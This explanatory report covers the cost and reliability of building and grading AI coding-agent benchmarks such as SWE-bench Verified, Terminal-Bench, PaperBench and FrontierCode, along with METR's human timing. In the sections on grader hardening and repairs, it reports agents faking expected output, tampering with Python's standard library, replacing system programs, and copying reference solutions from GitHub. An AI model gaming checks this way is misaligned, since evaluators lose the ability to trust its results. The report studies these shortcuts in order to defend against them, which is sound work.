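Bhatia and colleagues also applied the procedure themselves to 840 unlabelled tasks from SWE-Gym. Their seven reviewers were software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional development experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and agreeing on guidelines in daily meetings. They then reviewed the tasks over seven weeks, with two people assigned to each task, and the team met at least once a week to discuss disagreements.

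The work took about 882 person-hours, or just over an hour per candidate. Each review took about 32 minutes on average, roughly one and a half times the 20 minutes in the SWE-bench Verified estimate. At this pace, three reviews of each of OpenAI's 1,699 candidates would have taken about 2,680 hours, more than the estimate with four people. Moving to a new project often took a reviewer up to two extra hours.

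Despite this effort, the reviewers didn't agree well enough for the team to trust the labels. Bhatia and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. They set 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value, but weekly values ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue clarity and from about 0 to 0.39 for the tests. OpenAI's professional reviewers also fell short of 0.67, with values of a little over 0.2 for clarity and 0.41 for the tests, which Bhatia and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's published labels.

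With agreement this low, a different set of reviewers would have produced a noticeably different SWE-bench Verified. How much it helps to pay for more labels depends on the rule for combining them. In this invented example, 60% of candidate tasks are sound. A reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the sound tasks and misses 40% of the flawed ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. Each label costs $25, for 20 minutes of work at $75 an hour.

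| Rule for rejecting a candidate | Accepted | Flawed tasks among those accepted | Labelling cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 64% | 25% | $39 |
| Two of three reviewers flag it | 68% | 21% | $111 |
| Any of three reviewers flags it | 33% | 8% | $225 |
| Three of five reviewers flag it | 69% | 18% | $181 |
| Any of five reviewers flags it | 20% | 2% | $623 |

Adding reviewers does little to improve majority voting here, because each reviewer misses so many of the flaws. Letting any reviewer reject a task, as OpenAI did, makes the accepted set much cleaner but also rejects many sound candidates. Going from three reviewers to five nearly triples the cost per accepted task.

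The example probably overstates the value of extra labels, because it assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Reviewers who don't know a project well may all miss the same alternative solution. They may also disagree about what counts as a reasonable solution, and another vote wouldn't settle that. Bhatia and colleagues saw the most agreement on the tests in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and the least in the fourth, when they reviewed a project whose subject they didn't know well. They concluded that manual review on this scale needs developers who actively work on each project. Such developers are scarcer than general Python programmers and probably more expensive.

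### Flaws that survived the screening

The first outside audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested that the money had been well spent. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, published by Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that share to all 85 gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%. Brand and Denain put the true rate between 5% and 10%.

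Eight months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much worse result from an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them the tests require one particular implementation, and in 26 the tests check for features that the issue never mentions. The other seven have various problems.

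One of the 49 is task 4551 from Pylint. The developer's fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. A solution that organises the code differently crashes the tests before they check anything. One of the 26 is a SymPy task whose pull request fixed three issues. The task description contains only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Even if the 362 tasks outside OpenAI's audit were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks found in the audit would make up 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain deliberately judged strictly but found flaws in a smaller share of the hardest tasks, 35% compared with OpenAI's 59%. The two samples differ, and OpenAI put far more review effort into each task.

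Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, not only the hard ones. They gave two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, only the issue text and the tests, and flagged a task if both models concluded that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On a held-out set of tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. If the same error rates apply there, the true share of overly strict tasks is about 22%.

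Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by loosening the tests. From the 30 best submissions, they took 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the bug itself, and 61% passed once a model had relaxed the requirements that the issue didn't support. Because looser tests might also let wrong patches through, they loosened the tests in the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged, and only 29% of the failed patches passed. The comparison supports the flags as a group, although it doesn't prove that every patch that passed the looser tests is correct.

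| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 of 500 | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of 500 | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

Most of the 117 tasks can be solved. The best 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of them, compared with 88% of the other tasks. Many of the 117 meet the weaker standard, but they fail the stronger one, under which every correct solution should pass. By the stronger standard, the screening produced about 383 sound tasks, which raises its estimated cost from $340 to about $440 per sound task. Using OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks, the cost is about $405.

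Success by an AI system isn't reliable evidence that a task can be solved as stated, either. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Such memorisation was OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark.

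The 2024 reviewers were unlikely to find some of these flaws. A reviewer who reads a test has to imagine the correct solutions that would fail it, whereas a capable agent produces many of them. Dan and colleagues saw this in SWE-Bench Pro. In one audit, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In another, a model examined the failed runs of four strong agent set-ups and found 39 problem tasks that the comparison had missed. In 2024, agents solved too few tasks to provide this kind of evidence.

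### What it costs to repair a benchmark

OpenAI's February audit recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the company withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro already had detailed requirements written by people, so clearer instructions alone had not solved the problem.

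The problem is even worse in SWE-Gym, the collection that Bhatia and colleagues labelled by hand. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit in which AI models had to confirm every suspected flaw by running code, for example by producing a correct fix that fails the tests. The audit found that in 48% of the usable tasks, the tests reject a correct solution. SWE-Gym's builders had spent only about five minutes of human time on each task.

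Dan and colleagues report actual hours for repair work. Their two audits flagged 200 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, deciding whether each complaint was justified. At the $75 an hour from the SPICE estimate, this would cost about $30,000. In the new version, 68 of the 200 tasks were edited, 43 are unchanged and 89 were removed. The 404 hours don't appear to include the team's two earlier rounds of repairs.

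If the tests checked a behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, the engineers added it to the instructions without revealing how the developer had implemented it. They never changed a test to suit the instructions. If they couldn't describe the behaviour without giving away the solution, they discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, then wrote a solution to the edited task from the text alone. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

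Unlike a label, this blind attempt provides a correct solution by someone who didn't know the answer. It costs at least as much as doing the task, so it becomes expensive as tasks get longer. It also provides only one solution, so if the tests reject one in three reasonable solutions, a single blind attempt will miss the problem two times in three.

Frontier systems solve about 99% of tasks in the repaired version, and each of the 642 tasks has been solved by at least one of them. Dan and colleagues obtained these results with code-hosting sites blocked. Earlier, a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once it could no longer access GitHub.

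### Review in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench takes its tasks from volunteers and partner companies, so its reviewers can send a faulty task back to its author, whereas SWE-bench Verified's reviewers could only accept or reject a task. Early versions of Terminal-Bench relied on experts who recreated problems from their own work. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that the first version had too little checking. One task involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against automated access.

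For version 2.0, the team checked every task both by hand and with language models. In an interview on Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #1*, Alex Shaw, one of the benchmark's creators, said that a model compared each task with a written rubric, for example to see whether the instructions left out the required output format. The team then tested finished tasks for brittleness and ways to cheat.

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) reports that contributors spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of Terminal-Bench tasks. Some tasks took months of discussion and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. At $75 an hour, forty hours come to $3,000, about nine times the estimated cost of reviewing an accepted task in SWE-bench Verified. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the forty hours include writing the task and come from the most laborious cases.

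Even so, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 six months after its release. Nine needed fixing because something on the internet had changed. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for output from a different system, Spark SQL. Shaw said in his interview that agents had by then solved every task in the set at least once, so a single success had not shown that a task was fair.

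Terminal-Bench 3.0, which appeared in July 2026 with 74 tasks, has a longer review. Model judges and human reviewers check both proposals and finished tasks, and experts in the relevant field look for missing or excessive detail in the instructions. In trial runs, the task author's solution has to pass, and an agent told to cheat looks for shortcuts. Other agents attempt the task normally, and reviewers read the failures. According to *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026), written at the contributing company Scale AI, a task stays only if agents fail for lack of ability and not because of unclear instructions or a broken environment.

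The trial runs cost little compared with people's time. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined a record of the benchmark's production that covers 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, with $105,933 in logged spending on agents. That is about 45 runs and $166 per task, or roughly the cost of two hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. The same spending comes to about $1,430 for each of the 74 released tasks, although some of the 639 may have been meant for later releases.

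These runs alone don't settle whether a task can be solved. In the same record, agents had never legitimately solved 125 tasks. For 78 of them, the task author's solution passed and the researchers found neither a dominant technical fault nor a way around the grader. The author's solution failed on 14, technical failures dominated eight, and four could be passed only by cheating. The record didn't contain enough evidence to decide the remaining 21. Only 25 of the 78 had more than one recorded run of the author's solution.

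Flawed tasks attract anyone who needs a hard benchmark because agents score low on them. Among the candidate tasks that reviewers rejected, agents solved the ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and the ones judged too easy 64% of the time. Bercovich describes authors who start with a task that agents can solve and delete words from the instructions until the agents fail. His test is to restore the missing detail. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it measured knowledge of a single fact. Reviewers can also temporarily tell an agent which method to use. If the agent still fails, the grader may accept only the author's own answer.

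Bercovich considers the choice of reviewer more important than the number of reviews. An earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random. These reviewers had built tasks themselves and could tidy up the instructions, but they often couldn't judge whether the underlying problem made sense. He now wants a reviewer who has built a task before and could solve the one under review, and who ideally stays with the author from the first idea to acceptance. This matches what Bhatia and colleagues concluded about reviewers who don't know a project. These requirements make qualified reviewers harder to find for specialised tasks.

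The checks continue after release. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 of the 74 tasks after users reported unclear instructions or unstable results, or the team found such problems in its own runs. It also removed eight tasks, two of them for quality or compatibility problems that the team had failed to resolve. Every remaining task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

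## Building the grader

Most of the flaws that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified were in the tests that decide whether a fix passes. Question-answer items seldom have this problem, because the author knows the right answer in advance and the grader only has to recognise it in different wordings. An agentic task usually has many valid solutions. Two programmers rarely fix the same bug with the same code, so a grader can't just compare a patch with the reference solution. It has to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one, including those the task's author never thought of.

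Some benchmark makers simplify grading by choosing tasks that end in one short answer. OpenAI's BrowseComp asks for facts that may take hundreds of web pages to find, but a grader can check each answer against a stored string. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a web research benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, instead accepts long answers that may change from week to week, such as a list of furniture currently on sale. Tasks in both benchmarks take more than 50 actions on average, but BrowseComp has 1,266 tasks and *Mind2Web 2* has 130. Short-answer grading costs less but restricts the tasks a benchmark can include, and people who search the web often want something other than a single obscure fact.

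### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when a grader fails a valid solution, and a false acceptance when it passes an invalid one. Engineers often call them false negatives and false positives.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task that can illustrate false rejection. The agent had to set Linux permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations, while others inspected the permission settings. Suppose, for example, that only accountants may write to a folder, and that the task's author created an "accountants" group and assigned the folder to it. Linux also lets an agent leave the folder's group unchanged and give each accountant access by name. A test that tries to write to the folder, first as an accountant and then as a salesperson, accepts both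 solutions. A test that checks the folder's group rejects the second one, even though exactly the right people have access.

A task in METR's August 2025 study *Research Update* shows how a loose test could accept a wrong solution. The agent has to write a JavaScript function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting anything a reader sees as one character. Computers store many emoji as several units, and JavaScript's built-in slice method counts units, so it can cut an emoji in half. The instructions say the new function should not do this. The developers' test file contains 26 checks, and a function that only calls the built-in method would pass about half of them, including every check on the word "hello" and on Chinese text. Only the checks with Hindi text or emoji expose it. If the developers had tested only English and Chinese, the grader would have accepted this function.

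The two errors distort scores differently. If a share s of a system's solutions are valid, and the grader wrongly rejects a share r of the valid ones and wrongly accepts a share a of the invalid ones, then

measured score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

| True share of valid solutions | 10% false rejection only | 10% false acceptance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
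| 90% | 81% | 91% | 82% |

False acceptance mainly inflates the scores of weak systems, while false rejection mainly lowers those of strong ones. A grader that worked well enough for weak systems can therefore become the main limit on scores as systems improve. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. Its audit found 82 flawed tasks, so a system that solved all the tasks except those would score 84%.

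False acceptances are easier to overlook because people tend to investigate failures. The coverage labels for SWE-bench Verified, for example, dealt mostly with valid solutions that the tests would reject. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI also looked for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69). AI agents found it in only 4.1%.

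### Unit tests

Unit tests are the cheapest grader when a project's developers have already written them, as in SWE-bench, but many code changes come without tests. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned records of developers working with coding agents into 242 tasks. Because 57.9% of the reference solutions didn't touch a test file, they had AI models write the tests. Keeping only changes with good tests avoids this work, but METR warns that such changes may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work.

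According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains over 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total, or roughly $700 per job. End-to-end tests grade the programming jobs by operating the finished program much as a user would, so they depend less on how a solution organises its code. Experienced engineers verified these tests three times. If each verification took an hour, which is an invented figure, it would cost $225 per task at $75 an hour, on top of writing the test. In SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the AI system chooses among technical proposals, and the grader only has to check whether its choice matches the original manager's.

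Tests that measure speed need extra work because the same program takes a slightly different time on every run. *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to make existing code faster, timed each task's original code against itself, so that any apparent speed-up was noise. It discarded 15 tasks whose timings varied too much and kept 60. Even in those 60, the noise is between 4% and 13%, so a grader that rewarded smaller speed-ups would often reward noise.

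### Checks on the final state

If the task is to configure a server or edit a document, the grader has to inspect the state of the system after the agent finishes. In OSWorld, writing the scripts that do this took about twice as long as the set-up.

Some graders take much more work. Bercovich built a task that asks an agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The instructions are short, but the grader combines several kinds of evidence. It searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows files by their digital fingerprints. It then takes a screenshot, which must be at least 85% similar to reference images of the login screen. To confirm that the agent created the right user account, it checks for an account picture that exists on the disk only if the set-up scripts ran.

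Bercovich had trouble telling whether an installation was working, so he added a requirement that the agent set up remote viewing of the screen. The installation takes 30 to 60 minutes, and so does every full trial of the grader. The task never entered the official Terminal-Bench set because it took too long to run.

When correct work gives variable results, the grader needs a threshold, and finding one takes repeated runs. Another of Bercovich's tasks is to train a model of word meanings, which is tested by whether "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" gives "king". He ran his own solution 25 times, and "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the results. A cut-off of 10 would sometimes fail his solution, whereas a cut-off of 75 would have passed all 25 runs but might also pass poorly trained models. Bercovich never found a version of this test that satisfied him.

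### Rubrics marked by people

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, often with a weight for each one. It suits work that no single test can cover. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), for example, an agent has to write code from scratch that reproduces the results of a machine learning paper. OpenAI's team chose 20 papers and wrote each rubric with one of the researchers behind the paper.

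Each rubric is a tree whose top criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it are individual contributions, which the team split into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Every requirement at the bottom is either met or not met, and at higher levels a criterion's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

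The rubrics give credit for writing the right code and for running it, as well as for matching the paper's results, because early agents graded only on results would nearly always have scored close to zero. Together, the rubric trees have 8,316 requirements at the bottom level, an average of 416 per paper.

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Starace and colleagues report that each rubric took multiple weeks from first reading to final approval, and elsewhere that each took an expert several full days. The first figure may be calendar time and the second working time. They also found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality, which limits how quickly such a benchmark could grow even with more money.

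Human grading is also expensive, because every new attempt has to be graded and, in early trials, each one took an expert tens of hours. In the main experiment, six models attempted each of the 20 papers three times. At an assumed 30 hours each, grading all 360 attempts by hand would have taken 10,800 hours. The team therefore built an AI judge that graded an attempt for about $66, or roughly $24,000 for all 360.

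### AI judges that follow a rubric

An AI judge is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a person. This reduces the running cost but adds a construction cost, since someone has to check how often the judge is right. Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared several models' grades with the human ones. The cheapest model cost $8 per paper and barely beat random guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with people on 83% of the requirements at $66 per paper, and the larger o1 agreed on 84% at $830.

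With 416 requirements in an average rubric, 83% agreement means about 70 wrong verdicts per attempt. Some of these errors cancel out in the final score, but the rest make small differences between systems hard to trust. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper variant that grades only the code, without running it, for about $10 per attempt. For o1, the variant's scores correlated only weakly with those of the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is perfect).

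Human evaluators found the judge in *Mind2Web 2* to be 99% correct. Its grading is easier in one respect, because most criteria check simple facts, such as whether a cited web page gives the price in the answer. Each task has its own judge script, which uses a language model to extract facts from the answer and then checks them against the cited pages. The rubric trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603.

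Some criteria are critical. If one of these fails, the branch above it scores zero. Otherwise, the branch receives the average score of its non-critical criteria, or full marks if all its criteria are critical. An agent that has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget and gets four right scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't.

*Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of work for its 130 tasks, including the judge scripts, or about 7.7 hours per task. Writing the scripts entirely by hand would have taken longer. A language model drafted each script from a shared toolkit and corrected its own minor errors, and people then refined the script in two stages. At least two experts also attempted each task to check that it was feasible and its result could be evaluated.

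For *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 20 experts write 138 tasks, along with the rubrics and scoring scripts. In one series of tasks, the agent programs a board game. The grader opens the game, clicks through it and records the screen. One model scores the code, another scores the recording, and the grader averages the two scores. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as optimisation problems, the script applies fixed rules without a model.

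A separate panel of four experts reviewed every AgencyBench task and had to approve it unanimously. An objection sent the task back for revision, whereas under SWE-bench Verified's similar rule it removed the task. Stricter reviewers would therefore mean more reviews for AgencyBench, not fewer tasks. If, as a made-up example, each reviewer independently approved 90% of drafts, 66% would pass a given round, and an average task would need about 1.5 rounds, or six reviews. Li and colleagues don't report how many hours the reviews took.

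On 50 AgencyBench tasks, the AI judges agreed with four human experts at a kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Both groups followed the same rubric, so the result shows that the judges apply it much as people do, but not that it covers everything that matters. Terminal-Bench 3.0 is stricter. According to Bercovich, it allows AI judges only in rare cases, and the task's author has to show that they essentially never make a mistake, for instance with evidence that several different models always reach the same verdict.

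### What passing the tests leaves out

METR compared a cheap automatic grader with human judgement in August 2025. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, and none was good enough to merge as it stood.

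| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Only the first row describes behaviour that the developers' tests were supposed to check. The tests wrongly accepted one of the four solutions if a valid solution only has to do what the issue asks, and all four if it has to be one that the project would merge. The staff estimated that fixing the four solutions would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the original developers' time. Four solutions are too few for a reliable rate, both projects have unusually high standards, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models.

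A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that their approval rate for the AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The agents couldn't respond to reviewers' comments as a human developer would, so the gap measures how much the tests leave out, not the limit of what the agents could do.

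Maintainers who see a fix without its discussion or the project's automatic checks will reject about a third of the fixes that their own project accepted. Anyone who replaces tests with people will therefore need several reviewers per solution to average out such disagreement.

METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 tasks (3.7%). This is well below the shares of overly strict tasks in the audits of SWE-bench Verified, but with 27 tasks, a true rate of up to about 19% is plausible. Maintainers also reject working patches for poor style, so their review would miss some patches that the tests wrongly failed.

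### Paying maintainers to write down their standards

FrontierCode is an attempt to build the maintainers' judgement into the grader. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. At 40 hours per task, the total is 6,000 hours, and at $75 an hour each task would cost $3,000. The hours cover the whole task, but the steps that Lu and colleagues describe are mostly about grading.

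The grader still runs hidden tests and the project's build and style checks. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code. They must fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the bug. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how much it may change them. For qualities such as readability, a language model compares the patch with criteria the maintainer wrote. Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, likewise lists hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric.

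For open-ended FrontierCode tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution before the tests run. This prevents false rejections over names, a common problem that affected the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified. However, the verdict then partly depends on the model not changing anything important in the tests.

Much of the work goes into solutions that the benchmark will never publish. Each maintainer writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then a correct one that differs from the reference. If the first passes or the second fails, the maintainer revises the rubric. The maintainer must also write four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced lead reviews the result over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. Researchers also solve a random sample of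 the tasks themselves.

Lu and colleagues report a false acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, although elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers to both kinds of error. They made the comparison themselves, and SWE-Bench Pro is a weak baseline because OpenAI judged many of its tasks to be broken.

A stricter standard also creates new disputes about what counts as a false rejection. One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the maintainer had marked this as a blocker because the program would misbehave if someone later redirected the warnings. A grader that checks only behaviour would accept the solution. The right verdict depends on whether the benchmark measures working code or code that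 a maintainer wants to keep. The second standard takes far more expert time to define.

### Hardening the grader against shortcuts

Some false acceptances are accidental, but an AI system can also look for them, because it may have learned in training that passing the check is what counts. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents, in which more than 15% of tasks could demonstrably be passed without doing the work. In the simplest cases the agent faked the expected output. In others it altered Python's standard library or replaced programs on the machine.

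Some defences protect every task at once, so their cost is fixed. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the grader runs in a separate container and receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so a program the agent tampered with is not carried over. PaperBench reruns each submission on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. It also forbids agents to use the original researchers' code. A monitoring program and manual review caught 10 of 646 runs breaking this kind of rule.

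Other shortcuts are specific to one task, so someone has to look for them individually. In the Windows XP task, an agent might place the 12 files on the disk without installing anything, or show a picture of the login screen instead of running the system. The grader's other checks make each trick harder. Knowing the intended route makes it hard for a task's author to think of every trick.

Trial runs with strong models help with this. Bercovich has automated cheating runs for every proposed Terminal-Bench task to identify vulnerable ones before release. He also suggests showing agents the outline of the tests and checking whether they succeed suspiciously often. Weak models are of little use because the next generation may easily find shortcuts that they miss. For the same reason, tasks that survived last year's trials should be tested again with newer models.

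A single run isn't enough to find shortcuts. If an agent uses a given shortcut in 10% of its attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41% in five runs, 88% in 20 and 99% in 45. Terminal-Bench's production record shows about 45 runs per task at an average of $3.70 per run, although most of those probably served other purposes. At the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, 45 runs would cost about $1,200. People then have to read at least the suspicious runs to check whether the agent solved the task or used a shortcut.

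AI judges need the same treatment, because an agent can write its submission to impress the judge. Starace and colleagues did not test their judge against deliberately misleading submissions and left that to future work, so the judge's 83% agreement applies only to ordinary attempts.

Closing a shortcut can also make the grader reject valid solutions. After each change, the author has to check again that the reference solution and other valid solutions still pass. Terminal-Bench saves the files that agents produce, so it can regrade old attempts with the corrected grader without paying for new runs.

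## Timing skilled people on the same tasks

When engineers repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, someone who had never seen the original task solved each edited version from the text alone. A human baseline is a similar attempt, but timed. A successful attempt shows that a competent outsider can finish the task and pass the grader. It also gives the task's difficulty in hours, a measure that people outside the field can understand and that doesn't change as AI systems improve.

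Showing that a task is possible costs less than timing it. For METR's main study of human times, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made sure that a person had completed every task at least once. Many of those attempts were by METR's own staff or took place under different conditions, so they don't count towards the timings. A usable time needs outsiders who don't know the answer, the same conditions for everyone and preferably several attempts.

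The study covers 170 tasks from three sets. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are open-ended machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. The other 66 are single steps of software work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

### How METR times people

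METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

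For HCAST, baseliners work in the same environment as the agents, on an open-source platform called Vivaria. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. Baseliners earn a bonus for completing a task and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR pays for up to eight hours per task.

An HCAST attempt succeeds if it reaches the task's target score. METR combines the times of successful attempts using their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n times. Successes after 2 and 8 hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better, because a few very slow attempts pull up the ordinary average. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary average would make task times about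 25% longer.

METR timed the other two sets differently. RE-Bench baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as an eight-hour task. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The fixed time limit makes the cost of an attempt predictable, and even a poor attempt contributes a score, but it doesn't show how long anyone needs to reach a given result.

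For the shortest tasks, METR employees used a web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would be most of the recorded time for a two-second task. Employees attempted each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times. METR wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped five that more than one person failed.

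Single mistakes are penalized in very few of METR's tasks, partly because METR wanted to limit the expected cost of collecting human baseline attempts. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, since mistakes often have greater consequences in real work.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR uses these times to calculate an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues run each agent about eight times on each task and fit this formula to the results:

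p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is 50%.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. If β were 1, the model would succeed on 83% of attempts at a one-hour task and 33% at a ten-hour task. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons,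 which implies a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

Human performance affects the result because it sets t and, on tasks with a continuous score, the threshold for success.

If every human time is too long by a factor c, the fitted horizons are too long by the same factor, because multiplying both h and t by c leaves log h − log t in the formula unchanged. The time that horizons take to double doesn't change, so an error of this kind would not affect the doubling time of about seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported for 2019 to 2025.

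An error that grows with task length is more serious. If a task that takes t minutes is recorded as taking tᵏ minutes, a fitted horizon of h minutes becomes hᵏ minutes. Its logarithm grows k times as fast, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. If k is 0.9, a 10-minute task is recorded as about 8 minutes and a 1,000-minute task as about 500. A true doubling time of seven months would be measured as 7.8 months.

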